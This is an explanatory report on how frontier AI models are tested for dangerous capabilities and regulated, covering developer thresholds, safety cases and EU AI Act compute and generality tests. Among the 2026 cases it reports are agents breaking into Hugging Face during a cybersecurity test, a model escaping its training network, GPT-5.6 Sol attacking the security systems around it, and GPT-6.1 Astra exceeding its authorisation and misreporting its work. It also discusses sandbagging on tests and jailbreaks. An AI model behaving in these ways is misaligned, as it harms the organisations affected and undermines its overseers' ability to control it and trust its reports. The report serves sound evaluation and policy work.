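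The company repeats the process at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) as the last one it tested. If it can't confirm within four weeks of starting that its security matches the model's capabilities, it halts frontier development until it can.

### Three ways to test for a dangerous capability

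The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's report on its members' practices, describes three types of assessment that differ greatly in cost and in how directly they measure danger.

A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with one that the developer has already assessed. If the older model was safe to release with no special safeguards, and the new one scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can reasonably conclude that the new one is safe too. The developer can also approve a model about as capable as an older one if it applies the same safeguards. The assessment takes only days because the benchmarks are mostly automated, but it can miss a new kind of skill. For example, a model that can interpret images from a laboratory bench might help a novice more than a model with better general scores.

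A *bottleneck assessment* tests for a particular skill that experts think a would-be attacker lacks, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. Testers often use a version of the model with most of its refusals removed, since a motivated attacker may find a way around them. They commonly set the danger level at expert performance. If novices with the model still do far worse than experts, the bottleneck remains. The assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying. The Forum points out that the assessment can miss an attacker who combines two models with complementary skills.

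In a *threat simulation assessment*, researchers act out a large part of an attack with harmless substitutes. For example, they might give some novices access to a model and others only ordinary online resources, then compare how many in each group complete a series of laboratory tasks.

Estimating risk from such a comparison also requires a guess about attackers. Suppose 20 people a year attempt a biological attack, and the model would raise each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.02 to 0.1 a year, or from one every 50 years to one every 10. If 200 people try instead of 20, the expected number with the model is one a year. The estimate depends as much on the guess about attackers as on the model, and the Forum acknowledges that there is no agreed method for this step.

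Threat simulations are so expensive that the Forum doubts whether developers can run one for every model. They can also understate or overstate the risk. A small trial may miss a real effect, while a trial that gives volunteers a laboratory and a clear goal removes obstacles that would stop many attackers.

A developer would ideally start with the cheapest assessment and move on to more expensive ones only if that one can't rule out danger. In practice the order is looser, and a developer may run an expensive trial early to check whether the bottlenecks it assumes are real.

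### Too weak to be dangerous

All of this testing can support one simple claim, that the system is too weak to cause the harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an *inability argument*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting, and several British industries already use them. Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that it can contain, and illustrate them with reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond:

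- *Inability*: the robber is an infant.
- *Control*: the robber is in jail.
- *Trustworthiness*: the robber does not steal.
- *Deference*: the head of the security service says that the diamond is secure.

An inability argument, which claims that a model isn't capable of causing the harm in question, is attractive because it doesn't rely on any safeguard. But it takes a lot of evidence to support. To show that a model lacks a skill, testers have to fine-tune it on examples of the task and find that it still fails. They also have to argue that they have thought of roughly as many routes to harm as real attackers would, and that nobody will find a much better way to use the model after release.

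For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want a large margin of safety. Testers can measure this margin with easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model can't complete a simple exercise in breaking into a computer, it is far from being able to carry out a real cyberattack alone. The margin matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because the developer can't withdraw the model if somebody later discovers a better way to use it.

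Clymer and colleagues rate arguments from dangerous-capability tests as strong for the systems of 2024 but weak in scalability, meaning that the arguments won't work for much more powerful systems. They reason that a system able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably also have some dangerous abilities. The developer could then no longer truthfully claim that the system lacks such abilities, and would have to rely on controls, evidence about the system's behavior, or both.

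An inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, can stop being valid for one hazard while remaining valid for another. METR made an argument of this kind in June when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. In cybersecurity, OpenAI had been relying on safeguards instead since February, when it first treated a model as High capability.

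### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

A developer whose model stays well below every threshold can release it in full. If the model is above a threshold, the developer can add safeguards, give access to a few vetted users first, or delay the release. OpenAI did all three with GPT-6 Astra.

Under OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human intervention. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

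OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out this level for Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which also sets out some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also worked out how to take over a computer when its browser opened a web file.

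These results are much closer to the actual harm than a benchmark score is. But the expert tests OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system, and the first condition refers to "many" systems. OpenAI either had more evidence or chose the stricter reading of its own rule. The stricter reading is the sensible one, because wrongly treating a model as Critical causes some delay and inconvenience, while failing to recognize a Critical model could be disastrous.

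The rating also affected work inside the company. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff encrypted stored copies of the model, monitored everything it did with tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before wider internal use. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet the new rules. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. It held back its largest training run until 28 August.

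OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The public version refuses many requests for help with cyberattacks. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's advanced cyber abilities, and defenders were to get wider access later.

Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, its developer has to rely on safeguards. One safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests, which users may try to get around with prompts called *jailbreaks*. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers,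 separate programs that look for dangerous exchanges, and places stricter limits on suspicious accounts.

The second result comes from tests without a malicious user, in which OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

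The UK's AI Security Institute then got a less reassuring result. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in the institute's simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through third-party software it uses. The two tests put the models in different situations, so both results may be right, but OpenAI's result alone would have given too favorable a picture.

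OpenAI later used staged access for a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company released it on 5 November to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend access over the following weeks to everyone it had approved for advanced security work. The model had helped OpenAI write working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. These findings also help the people who repair Linux, and OpenAI had sent them 304 critical ones with proposed fixes. Staged access makes sense when defenders can use the head start to fix flaws before attackers get a similar model.

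### A model shelved for its behavior

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in reporting its work to users, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

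The problem here was the model's propensities rather than a capability threshold. If GPT-6.1 Astra was in the same capability tier as GPT-6 Astra, a policy with only capability thresholds would have allowed its release with the same safeguards. Propensities matter more as developers become less able to argue that a model is incapable of causing serious harm. In the diamond example, an adult's honesty matters because an adult could steal the diamond, while an infant couldn't.

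Mint reports that the model had become less likely to slacken when a task got difficult, and that OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. The trade-off is plausible because an agent that keeps looking for ways around obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. Better performance on long tasks may therefore come with worse behavior.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how close the decision was. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations but does not identify them. Comparison with a predecessor is also a weak standard if the predecessor was not good enough.

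Delays can start during training, well before release. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around the network restrictions on its training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI says it can now stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

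OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. IT之家 reports that OpenAI is also introducing safety cases throughout training, with stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended, and accepts that this will slow its releases.

### Who checks the developers

The wording of the thresholds leaves companies a lot of room for interpretation. The definitions in the earlier table rely on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", without numbers, so two honest teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that its report gives no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to require more safeguards.

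Microsoft defends verbal thresholds by arguing that the science is young and companies need flexibility. Numbers can also be misleading, as Astra's suspect score of 100% on ExploitBench shows. METR suggests that a company keep its verbal threshold and also publish benchmark scores below which it is confident that a model has not reached that threshold. Outsiders can then at least see when a model has scored above the safe range.

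A more serious criticism is that developers run and interpret the tests of their own models, and they lose money if they delay a release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frontier developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models, and some also separate the assessors from the executives who make the final decision. This protects the assessors from some project pressure, but they still work for the company, and the public sees only what the company chooses to publish.

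Outside evaluators are the main answer so far. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrowly defined cuts. METR can object to these cuts in public without revealing the removed material.

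Most other evaluators get less. The nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI started its own programme on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which a developer must rely on once it can no longer argue that its model is too weak to cause serious harm.

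These arrangements improve on self-assessment, but the companies still choose their evaluators. Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Even under the better terms, Anthropic made cuts to METR's public report on research speed, so readers can't check the conclusion. Clymer and colleagues propose a tougher system in which a separate group of experts would write a "risk case" arguing that the AI is dangerous, and a regulator would weigh it against the developer's safety case.

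A company can also change its policy. All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates, which they need because the science moves quickly. But a company can also use an update to drop a promise just when it becomes hard to keep. According to Semafor, Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for this change is that a careful company that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful one. But every company in a close race can make the same argument, so none would pause.

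OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a developer will sometimes stop even in a close race, but they followed incidents and worrying test results, and the company itself decided when to resume. California has started to make such policies legally binding. Its Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must include how they define and assess their capability thresholds, but the developers still choose where to set them.

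## Generality as a legal test in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates most AI products according to what people use them for. This works badly for a model that people can use for almost anything, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Which of these rules apply depends on how general and capable the model is.

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition applies regardless of how the developer puts the model on the market. It excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

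The Act adds further duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market.

| | General-purpose model | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal test | Significant generality and competence at a wide range of tasks | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or an equivalent impact |
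| Training compute | Over 10²³ operations, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content | All of these, plus model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity |

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways for a model to enter the stricter class. The model can have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation, which include the model's size, training data, number of users, autonomy and access to tools.

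This standard rises as the best models improve. A model could therefore stop counting as having high-impact capabilities because other models surpass it, even though it could help an attacker as much as before. Developers' voluntary thresholds don't have this problem when they refer to a fixed harm.

### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Neither "significant generality" nor "high-impact capabilities" has a unit of measurement, so the EU relies mainly on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. It includes the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, and says regulators should supplement the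 compute threshold with benchmarks.

The Act itself sets the 10²⁵ figure, and a model above it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission has to update the figure when technology changes, but it was still 10²⁵ in the version of the Act consolidated to 27 July 2026.

The 10²³ FLOP figure comes from the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which are not legally binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that it corresponds to the compute typically used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model of that size would reach 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) says that an earlier draft proposed 10²² FLOP. The same model would reach that figure after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

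The lower figure is only a guide. A huge model that only transcribes speech might exceed it and still lack significant generality. A smaller model might qualify because it can do many things well. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that a smaller version made from a larger general-purpose model also counts.

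A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This threshold spares most companies a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor guide to danger because a few hundred steps of retraining can restore knowledge that a developer tried to remove.

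A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. It can argue in the notification that the model nevertheless lacks high-impact capabilities. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. Capability tests could therefore affect a model's legal status, but the Act doesn't say which tests to use or what score is low enough.

### A proposed test for generality

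The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, asked outside experts for six studies on such questions. One of these, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), proposed a way to test generality directly. The study is advice and does not state the Commission's position.

Their procedure has five steps:

1. Decide exactly what to test, including which tools the model may use.
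2. Exclude models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks.
3. Test the model in four cognitive domains, using ADeLe's questions with annotated demands.
4. Convert each result to a scale based on how many people can answer questions of that difficulty.
5. Combine the four scores, or set a pass mark for each domain and count the passes.

The domains are attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Burden and colleagues chose them from a list of 14 to limit the work for developers, and accept that other choices would be defensible. They left out planning, social interaction and knowing one's own limits. A model can be general without being good at all three, but these abilities matter a great deal for some severe harms, so the test result would be weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

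The human scale is meant to make scores from different domains comparable. Suppose the average person gets 50% on each of two tests. On the first, everybody scores close to 50%, while on the second, scores range from 0 to 100%. A model that scores 40% is worse than nearly everyone on the first test but better than many people on the second. Comparing the model only with the average would hide this difference.

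Easy and medium questions need only dozens of human answers each, but hard ones need far more. If one person in 100,000 can answer a question, a test of 100,000 randomly chosen people has a 37% chance of finding nobody who can. Burden and colleagues suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts. Both options save money, but the top of the scale then depends on a fitted curve or an unrepresentative group. Researchers must also decide whether to compare a model with the general public or with people educated in the subject.

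### How the averaging rule changes the result

Suppose a model scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.3 in the fourth, and the cut-off is 0.7. The last column shows how far a developer would have to lower one score to keep a model out of the regulated class if the other three were 0.9.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Counts as general-purpose? | One score must fall below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
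| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 4 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean | (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3)^(1/4) | 0.68 | No | 0.33 |
| Harmonic mean | 4 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.3) | 0.60 | No | 0.42 |
| Minimum | Lowest score | 0.30 | No | 0.70 |

Counting the domains a model passes can also give either answer. With a pass mark of 0.7 in each domain, the model passes if the rule requires three of the four domains and fails if it requires all four.

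Burden and colleagues recommend the geometric or harmonic mean to regulators who want to be more cautious about classifying a model as general-purpose. Here, caution means hesitating to impose duties rather than guarding against safety risks. Because both means give heavy weight to weaknesses, more models escape regulation, and a developer can exploit this by making a model worse in a single domain. The arithmetic mean is the safer choice because it is the hardest of the four to exploit in this way.

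### What happened with real models

Burden and colleagues applied the three means to the 15 language models that Zhou and colleagues had profiled. The choice of mean made little difference because the models' scores were fairly even across the chosen domains. The study tried cut-offs from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and its published averages show that none of the 15 models would change class at any of them if a regulator switched from one mean to another. The cut-off itself mattered far more:

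| Cut-off on the ADeLe scale | Models that count as general-purpose |
| --- | --- |
| 3.5 | 8 of 15 |
| 4.0 | 4 of 15 |
| 4.5 | 1 of 15 (OpenAI's o1) |

The number of domains a model had to pass also changed the result for several borderline models. For this part, the researchers split comprehension from expression and logical from quantitative reasoning, so they counted six abilities instead of four domains. This gave each split domain twice the influence of an unsplit one.

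The study describes 4.0 as a cut-off that fits people's intuitions about which models are general-purpose, and gives GPT-4o as an example of a model that meets it. But GPT-4o's average in the study is 3.90. The four models that reach 4.0 are o1, o1-mini and two of DeepSeek's smaller models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. A rule using this cut-off would regulate the two DeepSeek models but exempt GPT-4o, which would surprise most people.

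The analysis also used ADeLe's original levels, so it didn't test the proposed human scale. The study mentions a human-normed score of 50% as a possible pass mark. If that means answering questions that half of people can answer, it is a far lower standard than level 4. About one person in 10,000 can answer a level 4 question by the study's formula, or about one in a thousand by Zhou and colleagues' original rule of thumb.

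Burden and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of a final threshold to the competent authority, and want it to publish its reasons and revise the threshold as models improve. This is reasonable, because the right threshold depends on how many developers the law is meant to cover, which no experiment can settle. But it also means the study has not turned "significant generality" into a usable legal test.

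### Finding the most advanced models

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, dealt with the stricter class. They proposed six public benchmarks and demonstrated the method with four of them, on 33 models. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. To calculate a model's overall score, researchers write each benchmark score as a fraction, multiply it by the benchmark's weight, add up the results and subtract 5.25. These are the weights:

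| Benchmark | What it covers | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

A regulator would pick a reference model and treat any model that scores at least as high as having high-impact capabilities. The study used GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an example, but suggested that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference by July 2025.

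To save money, a developer would start with MMLU-Pro and stop if its model scored below 65%. Otherwise it would run the science and mathematics tests. It would run the more expensive tests only if the model reached 40% in science and 45% in mathematics. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and thresholds every six months, and accept that some older models would then drop out of the class.

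The ranking hardly changed when any one benchmark was removed, but it depended heavily on how well the tests were run. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. The published table also gives Llama-2-7B, a small and fairly old model, an almost certainly wrong score of 73.3% on the hardest mathematics questions, compared with 47.6% for GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their results a proof of concept with known failures, and say a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

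### Compute thresholds compared with capability tests

Compute is cheaper to measure because developers already plan and record it, but benchmarks are also cheap. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest excluding any benchmark that costs more than $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days. Six benchmarks would then take at most $6,000 and 18 working days, which is trivial for a company that can afford 10²⁵ FLOP. Building the human scale would cost much more, though researchers could share it.

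Cost is a bigger problem for the regulator, which would have to rerun any tests it didn't trust. The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

A developer can also calculate compute before training starts, when there is not yet a model whose capabilities it could test. This gives the regulator time to prepare.

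A developer that wants to avoid regulation can train its model to fail the tests, or run them in a way that understates the model's abilities. To counter this, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest hidden test questions, statistical checks and reports from whistleblowers. They also expect developers to avoid low scores because these would put off customers. That deterrent is weak if a developer can advertise a score from its best set-up and give the regulator a lower one from the required set-up.

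Compute is harder to disguise, since a regulator can compare the reported figure with the training run's cost, duration and energy use. But a developer can legally stop training just below the threshold, or use better data and methods to get more capability from the same compute.

Capability tests are a more accurate measure of generality than training compute, at least when testers run them properly. In the generality study, DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model averaged 4.13, compared with 3.73 for the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. Model size is only a rough guide to training compute, which also depends on the amount of data, but the gap shows how misleading scale can be. Counting the compute that went into the smaller model's synthetic training data would correct some of the error.

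Burden and colleagues also plotted ability against training compute, but regulators shouldn't use that chart to set a threshold because its compute axis is labelled only up to 10²² FLOP. By the study's formula, training Llama-3.1-405B on its first 4 billion tokens would take that much compute, and developers train such models on trillions.

The best arrangement is to use compute to decide which developers must notify the Commission, and capability tests to decide which models belong in the stricter class. The Act already allows this, but only developers above 10²⁵ FLOP have a good reason to submit test results, since they can use them to argue that their models are too weak for the stricter class. The Commission should therefore use much of its limited testing capacity on efficient models below that threshold, which only it can move into the stricter class.

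### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The European Commission, in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, lists them:

- requesting information
- requesting access to a model in order to evaluate it
- requiring measures to reduce risk
- fining the developer
- restricting a model's availability, or having the developer withdraw or recall it

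A fine can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if the discussions are not enough. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. In September, after a series of incidents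 with AI agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of incidents in which their models had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine or a recall.

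Any case about these incidents would test the limits of the Act's definition, which excludes models that developers use only for research before release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face. If the courts reject this reading, a developer could have a very general and dangerous model in-house and face no duties under the Act until it put the model on the market.

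## What a capability profile leaves out

A regulator with a very good test of how general and capable a model is would still know only part of the risk. The test would measure what the model can do in one set-up at one time, but not what it tends to do, who will use it, or whether those people could use its help to cause real damage. Measuring capability well may also create risk, because developers can use the results to build stronger systems.

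### Tests that show less than a system can do

Students who run out of time in an exam may know the answers to questions they left blank. Something similar happens to language models, because testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on each task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, raised the cap to between ten and several hundred times its usual level on these three benchmarks:

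| Benchmark | Usual limit per attempt | Limit in the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 tokens | 10 million tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million tokens |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |

The full study covered seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. The researchers also let the models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and submit many answers to the same task. In some runs, the model received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right.

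Larger budgets substantially improved results in cybersecurity, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of command-line work, and helped less elsewhere. More worryingly, newer models usually got further with a large budget than older ones did. If an old and a new model both scored 30% on a small budget, but the old one scored 35% and the new one 60% on a large budget, a regulator who saw only the small-budget scores would think that nothing had changed.

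Some of the gains came from repeated attempts and from being told which answers were right, and real users don't always have that help. Nobody can tell a mathematician working on an open problem which answer is right. The test conditions are fairly realistic for hacking, the more dangerous use, because someone trying to break into a computer finds out at once whether it worked. The FrontierMath result is also based on only 12 problems.

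McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish a curve of success against tokens instead of a single score. The high-token end shows what a well-funded group could do with the model, and the low-token end shows what almost anyone could do. If the curve is still rising at the largest token budget, the testers have not found the model's limit. A flat curve doesn't prove that they have, because a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also flatten it.

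People also find better ways to use a model after its developer has finished testing it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as adding tools, improving prompts and choosing the best of several answers. For most techniques, getting the same improvement from more training would have taken more than five times the original compute, and for some it would have taken more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These numbers come from results published in 2023 or earlier, and each applies only to the tasks on which it was measured.

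Even if they are rough, these figures are awkward for rules based on compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If a technique is worth a fivefold increase in compute on some tasks, the model would perform those tasks like one trained with 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. Whoever added the technique would probably use far less than a third of the original compute, so they would not normally become responsible as a provider.

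*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that strong models can write supporting software that helps weaker models answer questions about nested beliefs, deception and other people's goals. The gains were large and reliable across 72 runs, though smaller when the model receiving help was already strong. A model's profile can therefore go out of date when another company releases a better model. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't control what software people attach to them.

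A developer should therefore test with everything a determined user could plausibly add, leave a margin for what it can't foresee, and test again when better tools appear. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the set-up can matter. Grey and Segerie suggest testing a model at several levels of tool access, from no tools to every tool that might help. The gap between those results also shows how much the developer is relying on keeping the tools from users.

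Testing does not establish a system's true maximum capability. Grey and Segerie write that tests for dangerous capabilities establish upper bounds, but this contradicts their point that no test can prove a capability absent. Systems may also underperform because they recognise that they are being tested, or for other reasons, and a bigger budget does not reliably correct for this.

### What a system tends to do

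Even perfect elicitation of an agent's capabilities would not show whether it will respect its permissions. In 2026, several agents acted outside their authorised scope during testing, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved.

Evaluators usually measure a propensity as a simple rate, such as how often a model gives a biased answer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that this rate depends on the mix of questions. They wanted a measure that would carry over to new tasks, as ADeLe's ability levels are meant to.

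Their method gives each question an *ideal band*, the range of a propensity within which a system is likely to succeed. Let θ be the system's level, *l* and *u* the lower and upper limits of the band, and *a* the steepness of the drop at its edges. The chance of success is then proportional to:

σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The first factor is small when the system has too little of the propensity, and the second is small when it has too much. Two adjustments bring the chance to 100% in the middle of the band and to roughly 50% at its edges. Without an upper limit, only the first factor remains, and the formula becomes the standard formula for a capability.

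Take the earlier choice between a certain $10 and two gambles, where the best option was a 50% chance of $30. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues put its band at −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion, where higher means more cautious. With a basic steepness of 1, their formula gives these chances of picking the best option:

| Risk aversion of the system | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| −1 (middle of the band) | 100% |
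| 0 | 90% |
| 1 (upper edge) | 54% |
| 3 (very cautious) | 4% |

The width of the band depends on the stakes. If a system has to pick the fuller of two pots, with $100 in the red one and $101 in the blue one, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly.

The experiment had four steps:

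1. The researchers wrote rubrics for four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and speaking confidently about things one doesn't know.
2. They produced about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each, so that wrong answers would reflect a tendency and not a lack of ability. GPT-4.1 estimated each question's band, so the method shares ADeLe's reliance on a language model as annotator.
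3. They ran 12 models without special instructions, and again with seven sets of instructions that ranged from a strong bias one way to a strong bias the other way.
4. They calculated which propensity level best explained each model's right and wrong answers.

The measured levels usually followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or more for most pairs of model and propensity. Without instructions, the models' levels varied widely. Llama 3.2 was extremely risk-seeking (−2.79), while Llama 3.3 was rather cautious (0.78).

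The method is useful for detecting when instructions shift a model's propensities, but these shifts are easy to cause, which is a safety problem. After a developer measures a model as cautious, a customer can make it reckless with a few lines of text. A propensity score therefore describes a model together with its instructions, and whoever changes the instructions needs to measure again.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then checked whether propensities improve predictions. They trained assessors on ADeLe's 18 demand levels, with and without the propensity levels that each question calls for. The first test used 360 questions, half of which could not be answered from the accompanying text, so a model that always answered would often be wrong. Adding the propensity levels usually raised discrimination by 0.02 or 0.03.

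The second test used six existing benchmarks that were not designed to measure propensities. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the average gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. On benchmarks left out of the training, where predictions are weakest, the average gain was 0.019, and 10 of the 12 models showed an improvement. Even this gain is small, given that ADeLe's own assessors scored 0.092 lower on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks.

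Exam questions probably reveal little about the effects of propensities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents, long tasks and social situations, which they leave to future work. They have shown that researchers can measure a tendency on a scale, but not that the scale can predict whether an agent will exceed its permissions.

For now, a company has to watch agents do realistic work and count how often they violate their permissions, which takes many runs. If an agent commits no violations in 300 independent runs, the company can be 95% confident only that the true violation rate is below about 1%, which could still mean as many as about 1,000 violations over 100,000 runs.

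### Who uses the system, and with what access

How much harm those violations do depends on what the agent can reach. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrow a rough formula from safety engineering:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

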